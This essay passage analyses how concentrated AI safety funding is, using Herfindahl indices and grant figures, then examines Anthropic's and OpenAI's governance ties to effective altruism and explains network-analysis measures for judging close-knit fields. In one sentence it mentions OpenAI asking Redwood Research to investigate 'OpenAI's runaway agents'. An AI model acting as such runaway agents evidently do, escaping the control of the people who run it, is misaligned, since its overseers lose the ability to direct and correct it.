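Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which here is the sum of each funder's squared share of the money. If ten funders each give a tenth of the money, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If one funder gives everything, it is 1. Squaring makes the large shares count for more, so a few tiny new funders barely change the result. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index.

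For the digest's 2025 figures, Coefficient's share contributes 0.72², or about 0.52, to the index, and the other funders together add only 0.02. The total, 0.54, is what slightly fewer than two equal funders would produce. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18. Those guidelines are about companies that sell things, but the comparison gives some sense of scale.

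The overview's estimates for labs and governments date from 2023, so including them means using older data. It put the safety spending of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company, at a combined $32 million a year, based on guesses about the size of each safety team and the cost per employee. The US National Science Foundation was spending $10 million a year on AI safety research, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy. The table below assumes the four companies spent equal amounts, which makes little difference to the result.

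| What is counted | Total | Largest funder's share | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy, 2023 | $80 million | 57% | 0.47 |
| Philanthropy, labs and US government, 2023 | $120 million | 38% | 0.23 |
| Philanthropy, 2025 | $554 million | 72% | 0.54 |
| Philanthropy, 2026 (expected) | $1.78 billion | 56% | 0.38 |

The 2023 and 2025 rows use different definitions of AI safety, so the rise between them may not be real. The two rows for 2023 are comparable, and adding the labs and the US government halves the index. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient's share of "all tracked funding" at 30 to 40%, probably because it also counts money from outside philanthropy. That share is about right if the total includes what labs spend on their own staff, but much too low for philanthropy alone.

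More government money can raise the index. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. If all of it counted as safety spending that year, the British government would have supplied about half the total and the index would rise to 0.32. But the money was for a longer period, and for purposes such as international coordination as well as research.

The overview's lab estimate is also badly dated. Anthropic had 164 employees when the estimate was made and now has 5,300, so the labs' safety spending must be far larger. If labs and governments had together matched philanthropy's $554 million in 2025, with the spending split equally among five of them, the index for that year would be 0.19 instead of 0.54.

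The wider index is the better test of the charge that Moskovitz and Tuna decide what the whole field studies, because a researcher can get a safety job at Google DeepMind without going to Coefficient. If the worry is about the watchdogs, philanthropy alone is more relevant, because a nonprofit that wants to investigate Google DeepMind can't reasonably depend on that company's safety budget.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation, asked Coefficient for $1 million and didn't get it. He wrote in a postmortem that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Rejected applicants often have a low opinion of the process, and Coefficient may have been right to reject the project. But if the field had five similar funders, he could have taken the same proposal to the other four.

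A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so two colleagues with unusual views can fund an unusual project without the rest of the staff agreeing. Applicants therefore have more than one person they can try to persuade, but all the grantmakers work for the same managers, so the index rightly counts them as one funder.

### Funders outside the circle

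The index can also make the field look more diverse than it is, because it counts organisations but does not account for where they get their money. Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026, appears in the digest as a separate funder with $20 million to give. Its first donors include three that already funded AI safety, namely Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its own money from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

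Some money comes from elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to academic safety research in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund chose a group of projects from more than 100 proposals, and recipients include Morgan State University and the University of Toronto. The fund gives applicants another option, but it won't reassure critics who worry about dependence on the labs.

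Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations led by MacArthur and Omidyar Network, has much more to spend than either of these. In October 2025 it announced that it would spend $500 million over five years. Spread evenly, that would be $100 million a year, about the same as Macroscopic plans to give in 2026. Counting the full $100 million would lower Coefficient's expected share for 2026 only from 56% to 53%. Much of the money will go to subjects such as democracy, education and work, which many people in AI safety would not count as part of their field. Whether to include Humanity AI in the total therefore depends partly on whether AI ethics and AI safety are one subject, which people have long argued about.

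The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to bring in other donors. Applicants can take some of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only as other donors contribute, and the fund's algorithm rates them more highly if they agree to this. But the fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, so even a very successful matching scheme would be small next to Coefficient's giving.

### When a large funder stops paying

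The FTX Future Fund lasted from February to November 2022. The overview estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August. The estimate leaves out later grants because FTX's bankruptcy forced many recipients to return them, and it may still be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier ones. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* calls the $32 million an annual sum, but it covers only about six months of grants, and the fund might well have given more in the rest of the year.

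The collapse removed roughly two and a half years' growth in AI safety funding, which rose by about $13 million in an average year over the period the overview covers. Other donors made up much of the difference in the field's total budget, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023. But this would have been little help to a researcher who had to return a grant and then wait for another fund's next round.

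A single organisation's revenue can vary widely from year to year. Redwood Research reported about $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. At that rate, they would have lasted a little over two more years.

The drop was probably less alarming than it looks, because American nonprofits often have to record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. A year of high revenue can therefore be followed by several with little or none. The filing doesn't include the donors' names or the reason contributions stopped. Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about $25 million over the years, and a pause between its grants would produce much the same numbers as a decision to stop funding Redwood.

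In November 2025 Coefficient awarded Redwood $36,566,000, more than twelve times what Redwood had spent in 2024. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended over $70 million more for the next two years. Redwood is now in no danger of running out of money, which matters because OpenAI asked it to investigate OpenAI's runaway agents. But Redwood went from living on savings to planning a large expansion because of one funder's decisions. If Coefficient's grantmakers had lost interest in AI control in 2025, no other funder on the digest's list could have replaced the November grant without spending more than half its annual budget.

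### Money from AI shares

People expect AI fortunes to multiply these sums, but little of the new money has reached anyone yet. The amounts below come mostly from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which examines the detailed terms of Anthropic's promises after its stock market listing, and from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The last row is a projection from *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay by Ransohoff (2026), an executive at the payments company Stripe. None of the amounts is for AI safety alone.

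| Sum | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2026, up to about July | $130 million | Granted |
| OpenAI Foundation's plan for health and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledged, with no timetable |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Shares set aside, with no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at about $95 a share | Pledged (outside estimate) |
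| Anthropic's match for those shares | $53 billion at about $95 a share | Promised (outside estimate) |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Pledged, revocable |
| Yearly giving from AI wealth | $37 billion | Modelled |

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The company's listing documents call these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the recipients are undecided. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* valued the pledged shares at $37.8 billion earlier in 2026. Sataua put them at about $79 billion in October, and at the listing price in November they were worth $112 billion, nearly three times the first estimate.

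The employees' pledges are closer to becoming grants. About half the staff take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches pledged shares, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. Many participants can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, the money may stay for a time in donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. In Asterisk's July debate, Rob Reich called these funds a scandal. Berger replied that they pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich accepted something close to that figure but said the average hides accounts that sit untouched for a lifetime.

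Anthropic's listing has changed what people can plan for more than what they have spent. Its shares now have a public price, which moves a lot. The Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion on the first day of trading and $144 billion two trading days later. That $12 billion drop is more than twenty times what all the funders in the digest gave to AI safety in 2025.

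The OpenAI Foundation already has a large stake in OpenAI and has given little of it away. It made $7.5 million in grants in 2024. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for more than 200 nonprofits, mostly for civic engagement, AI literacy and job training. It plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, and the digest's guess is that about $250 million of this will go to AI safety. Ransohoff valued the foundation's shares at about $220 billion in May, so $1 billion would be less than 0.5% of its stake. A private foundation would have to pay out 5% a year, or $11 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply. The Chronicle reported in January that all but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board.

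Ransohoff's projection adds the OpenAI Foundation's assets to those that Anthropic's founders and employees are expected to give, for a total of about $370 billion. She assumes they will spend 10% a year, or $37 billion, which Berger rounds to about $40 billion. He told Asterisk's audience that both inputs are highly uncertain because they depend on the value of two volatile companies. Reich noted that in earlier booms even the wealthy gave only about 1 to 1.5% a year. At that rate, the same $370 billion would yield around $4 billion to $5.5 billion. He also saw a case for a higher figure, since donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their money.

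How much would go to AI safety is even less certain. Anthropic's corporate gifts so far include $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places people in charities. The US Treasury Secretary says at least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a children's savings programme. None of this suggests that AI safety will get most of the money.

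A small part of the money would be enough to transform the field, though. The Moloch essay predicted that Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years. If other funders kept giving at the rate the digest forecasts for 2026, Anthropic's shareholders would need to add about $1.2 billion a year to reach 40%. That is roughly 5% of what employees have pledged, or 1% of the founders' pledge.

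Thousands of new donors would lower the Herfindahl index by diluting Coefficient's share, unless they all asked Coefficient to choose their grants. But they could strengthen the dependence charge if their wealth depended on Claude's sales. Most of the field's money now comes from a fortune made at Facebook, whose value doesn't depend on those sales.

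## Shares, trustees and family ties around Anthropic

Most of the ties that gave effective altruists formal power over Anthropic have ended. Critics who think the movement controls the company usually point to a marriage, some early investors and a board of trustees. These ties were real, but investors can influence a company without controlling it. Control requires the power to choose its directors or win its votes. Anthropic's seven founders now hold much of that power, and most of the rest belongs to a trust on which one of the four members has an obvious background in effective altruism.

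### The marriage

Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, which the White House memo listed under "The Anthropic knot", created the most serious conflict of interest between 2021 and 2023. Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and was its president. Karnofsky was then one of two chief executives of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest source of grants, and was in charge of its spending on long-term risks, including AI. Many of the grantees studied Anthropic.

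Karnofsky gave up that role in stages. In March 2023 he went on leave to work on safety standards for AI labs, and Alexander Berger ran Open Philanthropy alone. Karnofsky came back as director of AI strategy rather than chief executive, and left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that the company had not announced the hire and that he was helping to write its safety strategy.

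While he was a grantmaker, Karnofsky disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who had worked at OpenAI before she co-founded Anthropic. Much less is public about any recusals, which would have been hard to design. He could easily have recused himself from a decision on a grant to Anthropic, but the company also had an interest in grants to its evaluators, its critics and the think tanks that advise on AI law. Recusing himself from all those decisions would have left him little of the AI programme to run.

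Daniela Amodei's shares in Anthropic are now worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If she keeps her pledge to give away 80%, which Canelakes notes is revocable, about $16 billion would go to charity, eight times what Coefficient Giving expects to give to all causes in 2026. Her husband, Karnofsky, spent more than a decade choosing charities and presumably has views on where the money should go. Their marriage gave him a financial interest in a lab while he was a leading grantmaker, and her pledge could now make the couple one of the largest grantmakers in the field.

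Anthropic's stock market listing should make the family's arrangements easier to follow. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a close relative of a director or executive has a material interest. Karnofsky counts as a close relative because he is the president's husband and the chief executive's brother-in-law.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

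Open Philanthropy once obtained formal power over a frontier lab, but it was OpenAI, not Anthropic. In 2017, Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took charge of overseeing its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it expected the partnership to do more good than the money.

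The grant page also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela and lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei and Christiano were both researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy was candid about all this, but Karnofsky plainly did not recuse himself, since the deal put him on the board. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that Karnofsky, its leader, shared a house with two of the grantee's researchers, who were also advisers to Open Philanthropy. Readers couldn't tell from this whether it would have made the same grant to a lab run by strangers.

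Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board is the strongest evidence that movement money has bought a say in a lab. But he left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI to found a competitor.

### The early investors

Effective altruism's donors provided much of Anthropic's early funding. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, also invested. A year later FTX supplied about $500 million of a $580 million round. By then Anthropic had raised roughly $700 million, most of it from people or organisations that also paid for AI safety work.

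FTX is no longer tied to Anthropic, because its bankruptcy estate sold its entire stake. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% and the proceeds at $884 million, but that figure covers only the first sale, of about two-thirds of the shares, in March 2024. The estate sold the rest a few months later, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion. FTX had little power even while it held the shares. Dario Amodei has said that he saw warning signs in Sam Bankman-Fried, so he gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

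Moskovitz moved an Anthropic stake reportedly worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, so he no longer profits from it personally.

Tallinn still has a financial tie to Anthropic. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the early backers who stood to gain from the listing. He has mixed feelings about the investment, and told Semafor in 2023 that it was good to have a lab focused on safety but that another lab also meant proliferation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes his money, recommended a grant to METR in 2025. METR's rule against donations from employees of AI companies doesn't, on its face, apply to their investors, so a major backer of Anthropic can help pay for the group that evaluates the company. This seems a bigger gap than letting a junior engineer donate $500 would be.

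### The later investors

Anthropic raised much larger sums once cloud companies began investing. Amazon started in 2023 and put in about $8 billion over several instalments, with commitments for much more, according to Fortune (2026). Google held roughly 14% under an agreement that capped its stake at 15%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it went public. The two early rounds were about 0.5% of that total.

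*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the listing. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those stakes are worth about $220 billion and $200 billion. The stakes carry no votes on general matters, and neither do the $26 billion of shares that Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought privately alongside the public offering.

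Several of these companies can also influence Anthropic as suppliers of its chips and computing power. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments falling due within a year, and its managers have much more reason to worry about upsetting Google than about upsetting Tallinn. A revenue target also rewards fast growth, which fits badly with the idea that Anthropic's backers want to slow AI down.

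### The trust and its changing membership

Critics cite Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust most often as evidence of control. The trust exists to keep the company to its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company created a special class of shares for the trust, which pay nothing but let the trustees elect directors. The trustees could elect only a minority of the board at first and later gained the right to elect a majority.

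All five of the first trustees had links to effective altruism or its funders:

- Zachary Robinson had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He later became head of the Centre itself.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell has supported for years.
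- Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford.
- Paul Christiano was Karnofsky's former housemate and Open Philanthropy's former adviser.

Christiano's appointment created the most direct conflict. METR had begun as a team inside his Alignment Research Center and was still becoming independent when he was appointed, so he briefly had a governing role at both a lab and a group that tested its models.

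Four of the five have left. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined. Shah remains and chairs the trust.

The other current members are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat is empty. Some of these people can still be linked to the movement. Fontaine's think tank, for example, has received Open Philanthropy grants. But Bernanke had already won a Nobel Prize and spent eight years at the central bank, and it would be silly to call him an effective altruist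 because of who he serves with.

When the members with movement ties left, the trust also lost most of its AI safety expertise. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety among other subjects, but no current trustee is known mainly for AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The new membership should reassure people who fear that effective altruists are steering Anthropic, but those who want someone to stop a dangerous training run may well prefer a safety researcher like Christiano to an astrophysicist.

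Cuéllar's case is more troubling than the old GiveWell connections. He left the trust in August 2026, after about seven months, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He had also been president of the Carnegie Endowment when Karnofsky worked there. Anthropic stresses that trustees hold no shares, don't take part in its profits and are paid only for their time. Those rules don't address the prospect of a job at the company. A cooling-off period, like the one Miles Brundage and his colleagues propose for auditors, would have reduced the problem. Cuéllar may not have been considering a job at Anthropic while he was a trustee, but outsiders can't know.

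### Who can outvote whom

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors* reports that its appointees became a majority in April 2026. The four were Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's first White House; and Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. None has an obvious tie to effective altruism. But Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee who worked on its AI grants, was a director until 2024, when Anthropic announced that he was stepping down to focus on his grantmaking.

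Anthropic changed the balance of power when it went public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a single "Class F" share held by a company that the seven founders own. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

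Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say over the controlling vote, so their charitable pledge would spread Anthropic's wealth but leave control with the founders. They lose their majority only if fewer than three of the seven remain at the company for 90 days.

The trust is weaker than its four seats suggest. Zinner reports that one of those seats needs an additional approval. The trustees choose directors, but Anthropic expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as also letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. On that reading, the trust can check the founders only as long as the employees don't side with them. Its independence would matter most in a serious dispute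 about safety, which might well split the employees.

Rijo found two irrevocable proxies in the S-1 exhibits that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities. The charities keep the economic value of the shares but can't use them to oppose him.

Amodei's power to vote the charities' shares matters little in an ordinary vote, because the founders' special share already decides the result. It could matter if the founders fell out. When a majority of them can't agree how to use the special share, its 50.1% of the votes follows the split among ordinary shareholders, including the charities. Amodei's votes, from his own shares and the charities', would then also affect how that 50.1% is cast. How much this helps him depends on how many shares the charities own.

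### Whether Anthropic's leaders belong to the movement

If Anthropic's founders are effective altruists, one could say that effective altruists hold 50.1% of its general votes. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to William MacAskill, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement wasn't a theme of the organisation.

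A post on the EA Forum soon accused them of being less than honest about the connection. It pointed out that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge, had written for GiveWell's blog and had shared the house with Karnofsky and Christiano. It also cited Anthropic's early investors and the backgrounds of the trustees at the time.

The post is convincing about where Anthropic came from, and a story told by Jared Kaplan, another founder, supports it. According to the Associated Press, Kaplan recalled in April 2025 that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing how to investigate which charitable causes could do the most good, a question central to effective altruism.

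But the post doesn't prove the denials false. Daniela Amodei was talking about how she describes herself, and people drift away from movements or never join the ones their friends belong to. Anthropic also had good reasons to keep its distance from the movement after the FTX scandal, and a hostile White House has since given it more. Her statement may therefore be true and still lead people to underestimate the company's past ties to the movement.

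Control depends less on the label than on whether anyone in the movement can tell the founders what to do. Coefficient Giving can't dismiss Dario Amodei or withhold a grant that Anthropic needs. If he acts on ideas he learned from effective altruists, they have real influence on him, but only the kind a university has on its graduates.

### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI's board gave people with movement ties a chance to use formal power over a lab. In November 2023 its six members included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, who was on a board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Together with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive.

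OpenAI's board reportedly asked Dario Amodei to replace Sam Altman and to consider merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

The two OpenAI directors with links to effective altruism couldn't have removed Altman without two others who had no comparable links, though critics often call his removal an effective altruist coup. A law firm that later reviewed the decision for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about the safety of the company's products. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they lost because the staff and the main investor wouldn't accept the decision. Anthropic's trustees could meet the same resistance if they ever used their majority against the founders.

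Of the main ties that still exist at the two companies, the ones that confer the most power belong to Anthropic's founders and commercial partners.

| Tie | Source | Still live? | Power it confers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei | Mathews and Goldman | Yes, but he left grantmaking by April 2024 | Shared wealth and perhaps a say in her giving |
| Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI | Its 2017 grant page | Ended in 2021 | One director's vote |
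| Muehlhauser's seat at Anthropic | Anthropic's 2024 announcement | Ended in 2024 | One director's vote |
| Tallinn's investment in Anthropic | Coverage of its draft filing | Yes, as of mid-2026 | Financial interest, but no control |
| Moskovitz's Anthropic shares | Press reports | Moved to a nonprofit vehicle in 2025 | Possible money for his causes |
| FTX's Anthropic shares | Augment | Sold in 2024 | None |
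| Amazon's and Google's shares | Zinner | Yes | No general votes, but strong contract rights |
| Trustees from the movement | Anthropic and Lichtenberg | One of the original five remains | One of four current votes on the trust |
| Founders' special share | Anthropic | Yes | 50.1% of general votes |
| Proxies over two charities' shares | Rijo | Yes, as of October 2026 | Extra votes for Dario Amodei |
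| Toner and McCauley at OpenAI | Public biographies | Ended in 2023 | Two of six directors' votes |

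## What network analysis measures and what it has found

Outsiders can assess individual ties, such as Holden Karnofsky's marriage or Jaan Tallinn's shares. It is harder to tell whether AI safety has more such ties than other fields of its size, because that requires counting ties among hundreds of people and organisations. Network analysis is a set of methods for doing this.

A network consists of nodes (here, people or organisations) and edges (the ties between them). Suppose there are five nonprofits, A to E, and we draw an edge wherever two of them share a director. A, B and C all share directors with one another, C also shares one with D, and E shares none. A, B and C do research, while D and E work on policy.

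| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density | Edges as a share of all possible pairs | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Degree centrality | How many edges a node has | 3 for C, 0 for E |
| Betweenness centrality | How often a node lies on the shortest path between two others | C lies on every path from D to A or B |
| Clustering | How often two nodes with a neighbour in common also have an edge between them | 3 of 5 cases, or 60% |
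| Same-group preference (homophily) | Share of edges that join two nodes of the same kind | 3 of 4, or 75% |

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. In the example, 4 of the 10 possible pairs join organisations of the same kind, so if the nonprofits shared directors at random, we would expect 40% of the edges to do so. The actual share is much higher, at 75%, but with only four edges the difference could easily be due to chance.

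Density is especially misleading when comparing fields of different sizes. If everyone has 30 professional contacts, each person knows 3% of a field of 1,000 people but only 0.03% of a field of 100,000. The smaller field is a hundred times denser, even though its members have no more contacts. A finding that AI safety is denser than medicine would therefore mainly reflect its smaller size.

### How flattening creates ties

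Much of the data on the AI safety network comes from lists of who sits on which board and who funds whom. These lists form two-mode networks, which have two kinds of node and edges only between different kinds, such as a person and a board or a funder and a grantee. Analysts often convert them into networks with one kind of node. *The structure and function of complex networks* gives the standard example of board interlocks, in which two boards are connected if they share at least one member.

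Flattening can produce many ties from very little data. A funder with 20 grantees has 20 ties. If we drop the funder and connect every pair of its grantees, we get 190 ties (20 × 19 ÷ 2), although the people running those organisations may never have met. The 20 grantees now have a density of 100% and perfect clustering.

AI safety has a little over 100 organisations. If a single funder supported all of them, every pair would look connected. Those connections would show only that one funder supports everybody, and the funder's share of the money is a better measure of that.

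People on several boards have a similar effect. Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, note that one director on ten boards creates 45 ties among companies, the same number as 45 directors who each sit on two boards. The density would be about the same, but if one director retired, the network would lose all 45 ties in the first case and only one in the second.

Analysts can reduce the inflation by giving each flattened tie less weight when it comes from a large group. If each of the 190 pairs among the funder's 20 grantees counts as 1/19 of a tie, the pairs add up to 10 ties. Keeping both kinds of node is usually better, since a reader can then see that the ties all run through one funder.

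The ties treated as alike also differ in what can pass along them. Chu and Davis consider a shared director a strong tie because directors meet face to face, often for a whole day every month or two, and can carry news in both directions. Two organisations with the same funder have no such channel unless someone creates one. Findings about shared directors therefore may not apply to shared funders.

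### How easy it is to find a link

Critics often trace a chain from one person to another through mutual contacts. Such chains are easy to find even if people know few of their colleagues. If everyone in a field of 1,000 has 30 contacts chosen at random, two people will have 0.9 contacts in common on average. The chance that they have none is about e^−0.9, or 41%, so there is about a 59% chance that somebody knows them both.

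The journalist is much more likely to find a chain from Ann to Ben if it can have two people between them, so that a contact of Ann's knows a contact of Ben's. There are about 900 ways to pair one of her contacts with one of his, and each pair has a 3% chance of knowing each other. On average, 27 of the pairs will know each other, and the chance that none do is less than one in 100 billion.

Even if a real conspiracy between Ann and Ben would always leave a mutual contact for the journalist to find, finding one should multiply the odds of a conspiracy by only about 1.7, because there was a 59% chance of finding one without a conspiracy. Finding a chain with two people in the middle should hardly change the odds. A journalist who checks ten separate pairs and publishes only the mutual contacts that turn up will almost certainly find at least one. The links that the Stanford Review traced from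 the July letter's organisers should be discounted for the same reason.

Real contacts aren't random. Two evaluators who work in Berkeley probably have dozens of contacts in common, while an evaluator in Berkeley and a lobbyist in Brussels may have none, so the 59% figure could be far too low for some pairs and far too high for others. To judge whether a field is unusually close-knit, we need a baseline that resembles it more closely than 1,000 people with 30 random contacts each.

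### Comparing a network with chance

Newman, Strogatz and Watts worked out such a baseline for two-mode networks in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*. From data on the boards of 914 of the largest American companies in 1999, they kept only how many boards each director sat on and how many directors each board had. They then calculated what the network would look like if directors were otherwise assigned to boards at random. They did the same for actors who appeared in films together and scientists who wrote papers together.

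| Network | Clustering expected by chance | Actual clustering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company directors | 0.590 | 0.588 |
| Film actors | 0.084 | 0.199 |
| Physicists | 0.192 | 0.452 |
| Biomedical researchers | 0.042 | 0.088 |

Company directors have the highest clustering in the table, but it is almost exactly what chance would produce, so it doesn't show that they are unusually cliquish. A director on a ten-person board has nine colleagues, who are all colleagues of one another, and most directors sit on only one board. Physicists have lower clustering, but more than twice as much as chance predicts, perhaps because they introduce their collaborators to each other.

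More boards than expected by chance had very few interlocks or very many, because directors with many seats tended to sit with others who also had many. Newman, Strogatz and Watts concluded that a random network is most useful as a null model, a baseline we can learn from by seeing where the real network differs from it.

Conyon and Muldoon (2005), in *The Small World Network Structure of Boards of Directors*, found that boards in the United States, Britain and Germany were no more clustered than a random model predicts. In *Ownership and Control*, the same pair used a different random model and looked at who owns British firms as well as who sits on their boards. They found that network decidedly more "clubby" than chance would predict. A claim that a field is unusually close-knit can therefore depend on which ties researchers count and which random model they use for comparison.

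### What shared directors change

Sociologists have studied board interlocks for more than a century, at first because they suspected that a few bankers controlled American industry. Early researchers mostly assumed that a well-connected elite must be powerful, and later ones tried to measure what the connections did. Mizruchi's widely cited review, *What Do Interlocks Do?* (1996), examines the causes and consequences of interlocks and the main criticisms of the research. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon list possible interpretations of interlocks that range from one firm's control of another to accidental connections that matter very little.

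The best evidence that ties between boards matter is that practices spread through them. In the 1980s many companies adopted "poison pills", which make a hostile takeover more expensive. Chu and Davis report that a tie to one company that already had a poison pill raised a company's rate of adoption by about 60%, compared with having no such ties. Three ties more than doubled the rate, and six raised it to about two and a half times.

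Executives who sit on the same board also tend to be closer politically. Chu and Davis describe a study of 1980 data on how executives divided their political donations between the parties. The Republican share differed by an average of 24 percentage points between two executives on the same board, compared with 34 points between executives in general. Sharing a board mattered much more than working in the same industry or state, but a 24-point difference is still far from unanimity.

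*Nothing but Net*, which discusses networks and status among large firms, reports that companies with many interlocks were more likely to buy other businesses, adopt takeover defences and take part in political policy organisations, even after researchers accounted for the companies' size and performance. But having many interlocks had little relation to how well a company performed.

In a 2003 paper, Gerald Davis, Mina Yoo and Wayne Baker studied nearly 7,700 directors of the thousand largest American companies and found that the boards were, on average, 3.7 steps apart. In the University of Michigan's *America's corporate boards are separated by just four handshakes*, Davis says that such a network helps information travel quickly but that its structure isn't "sufficient to forge a common world view" among directors. Short chains connected corporate directors who didn't all think alike,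 so short chains in AI safety aren't enough to show a single shared agenda.

If these findings carry over to nonprofits, an AI safety group whose director also sits on another group's board will probably copy some of the other group's practices, such as its conflict-of-interest policy. They are much weaker evidence that one group controls the other.

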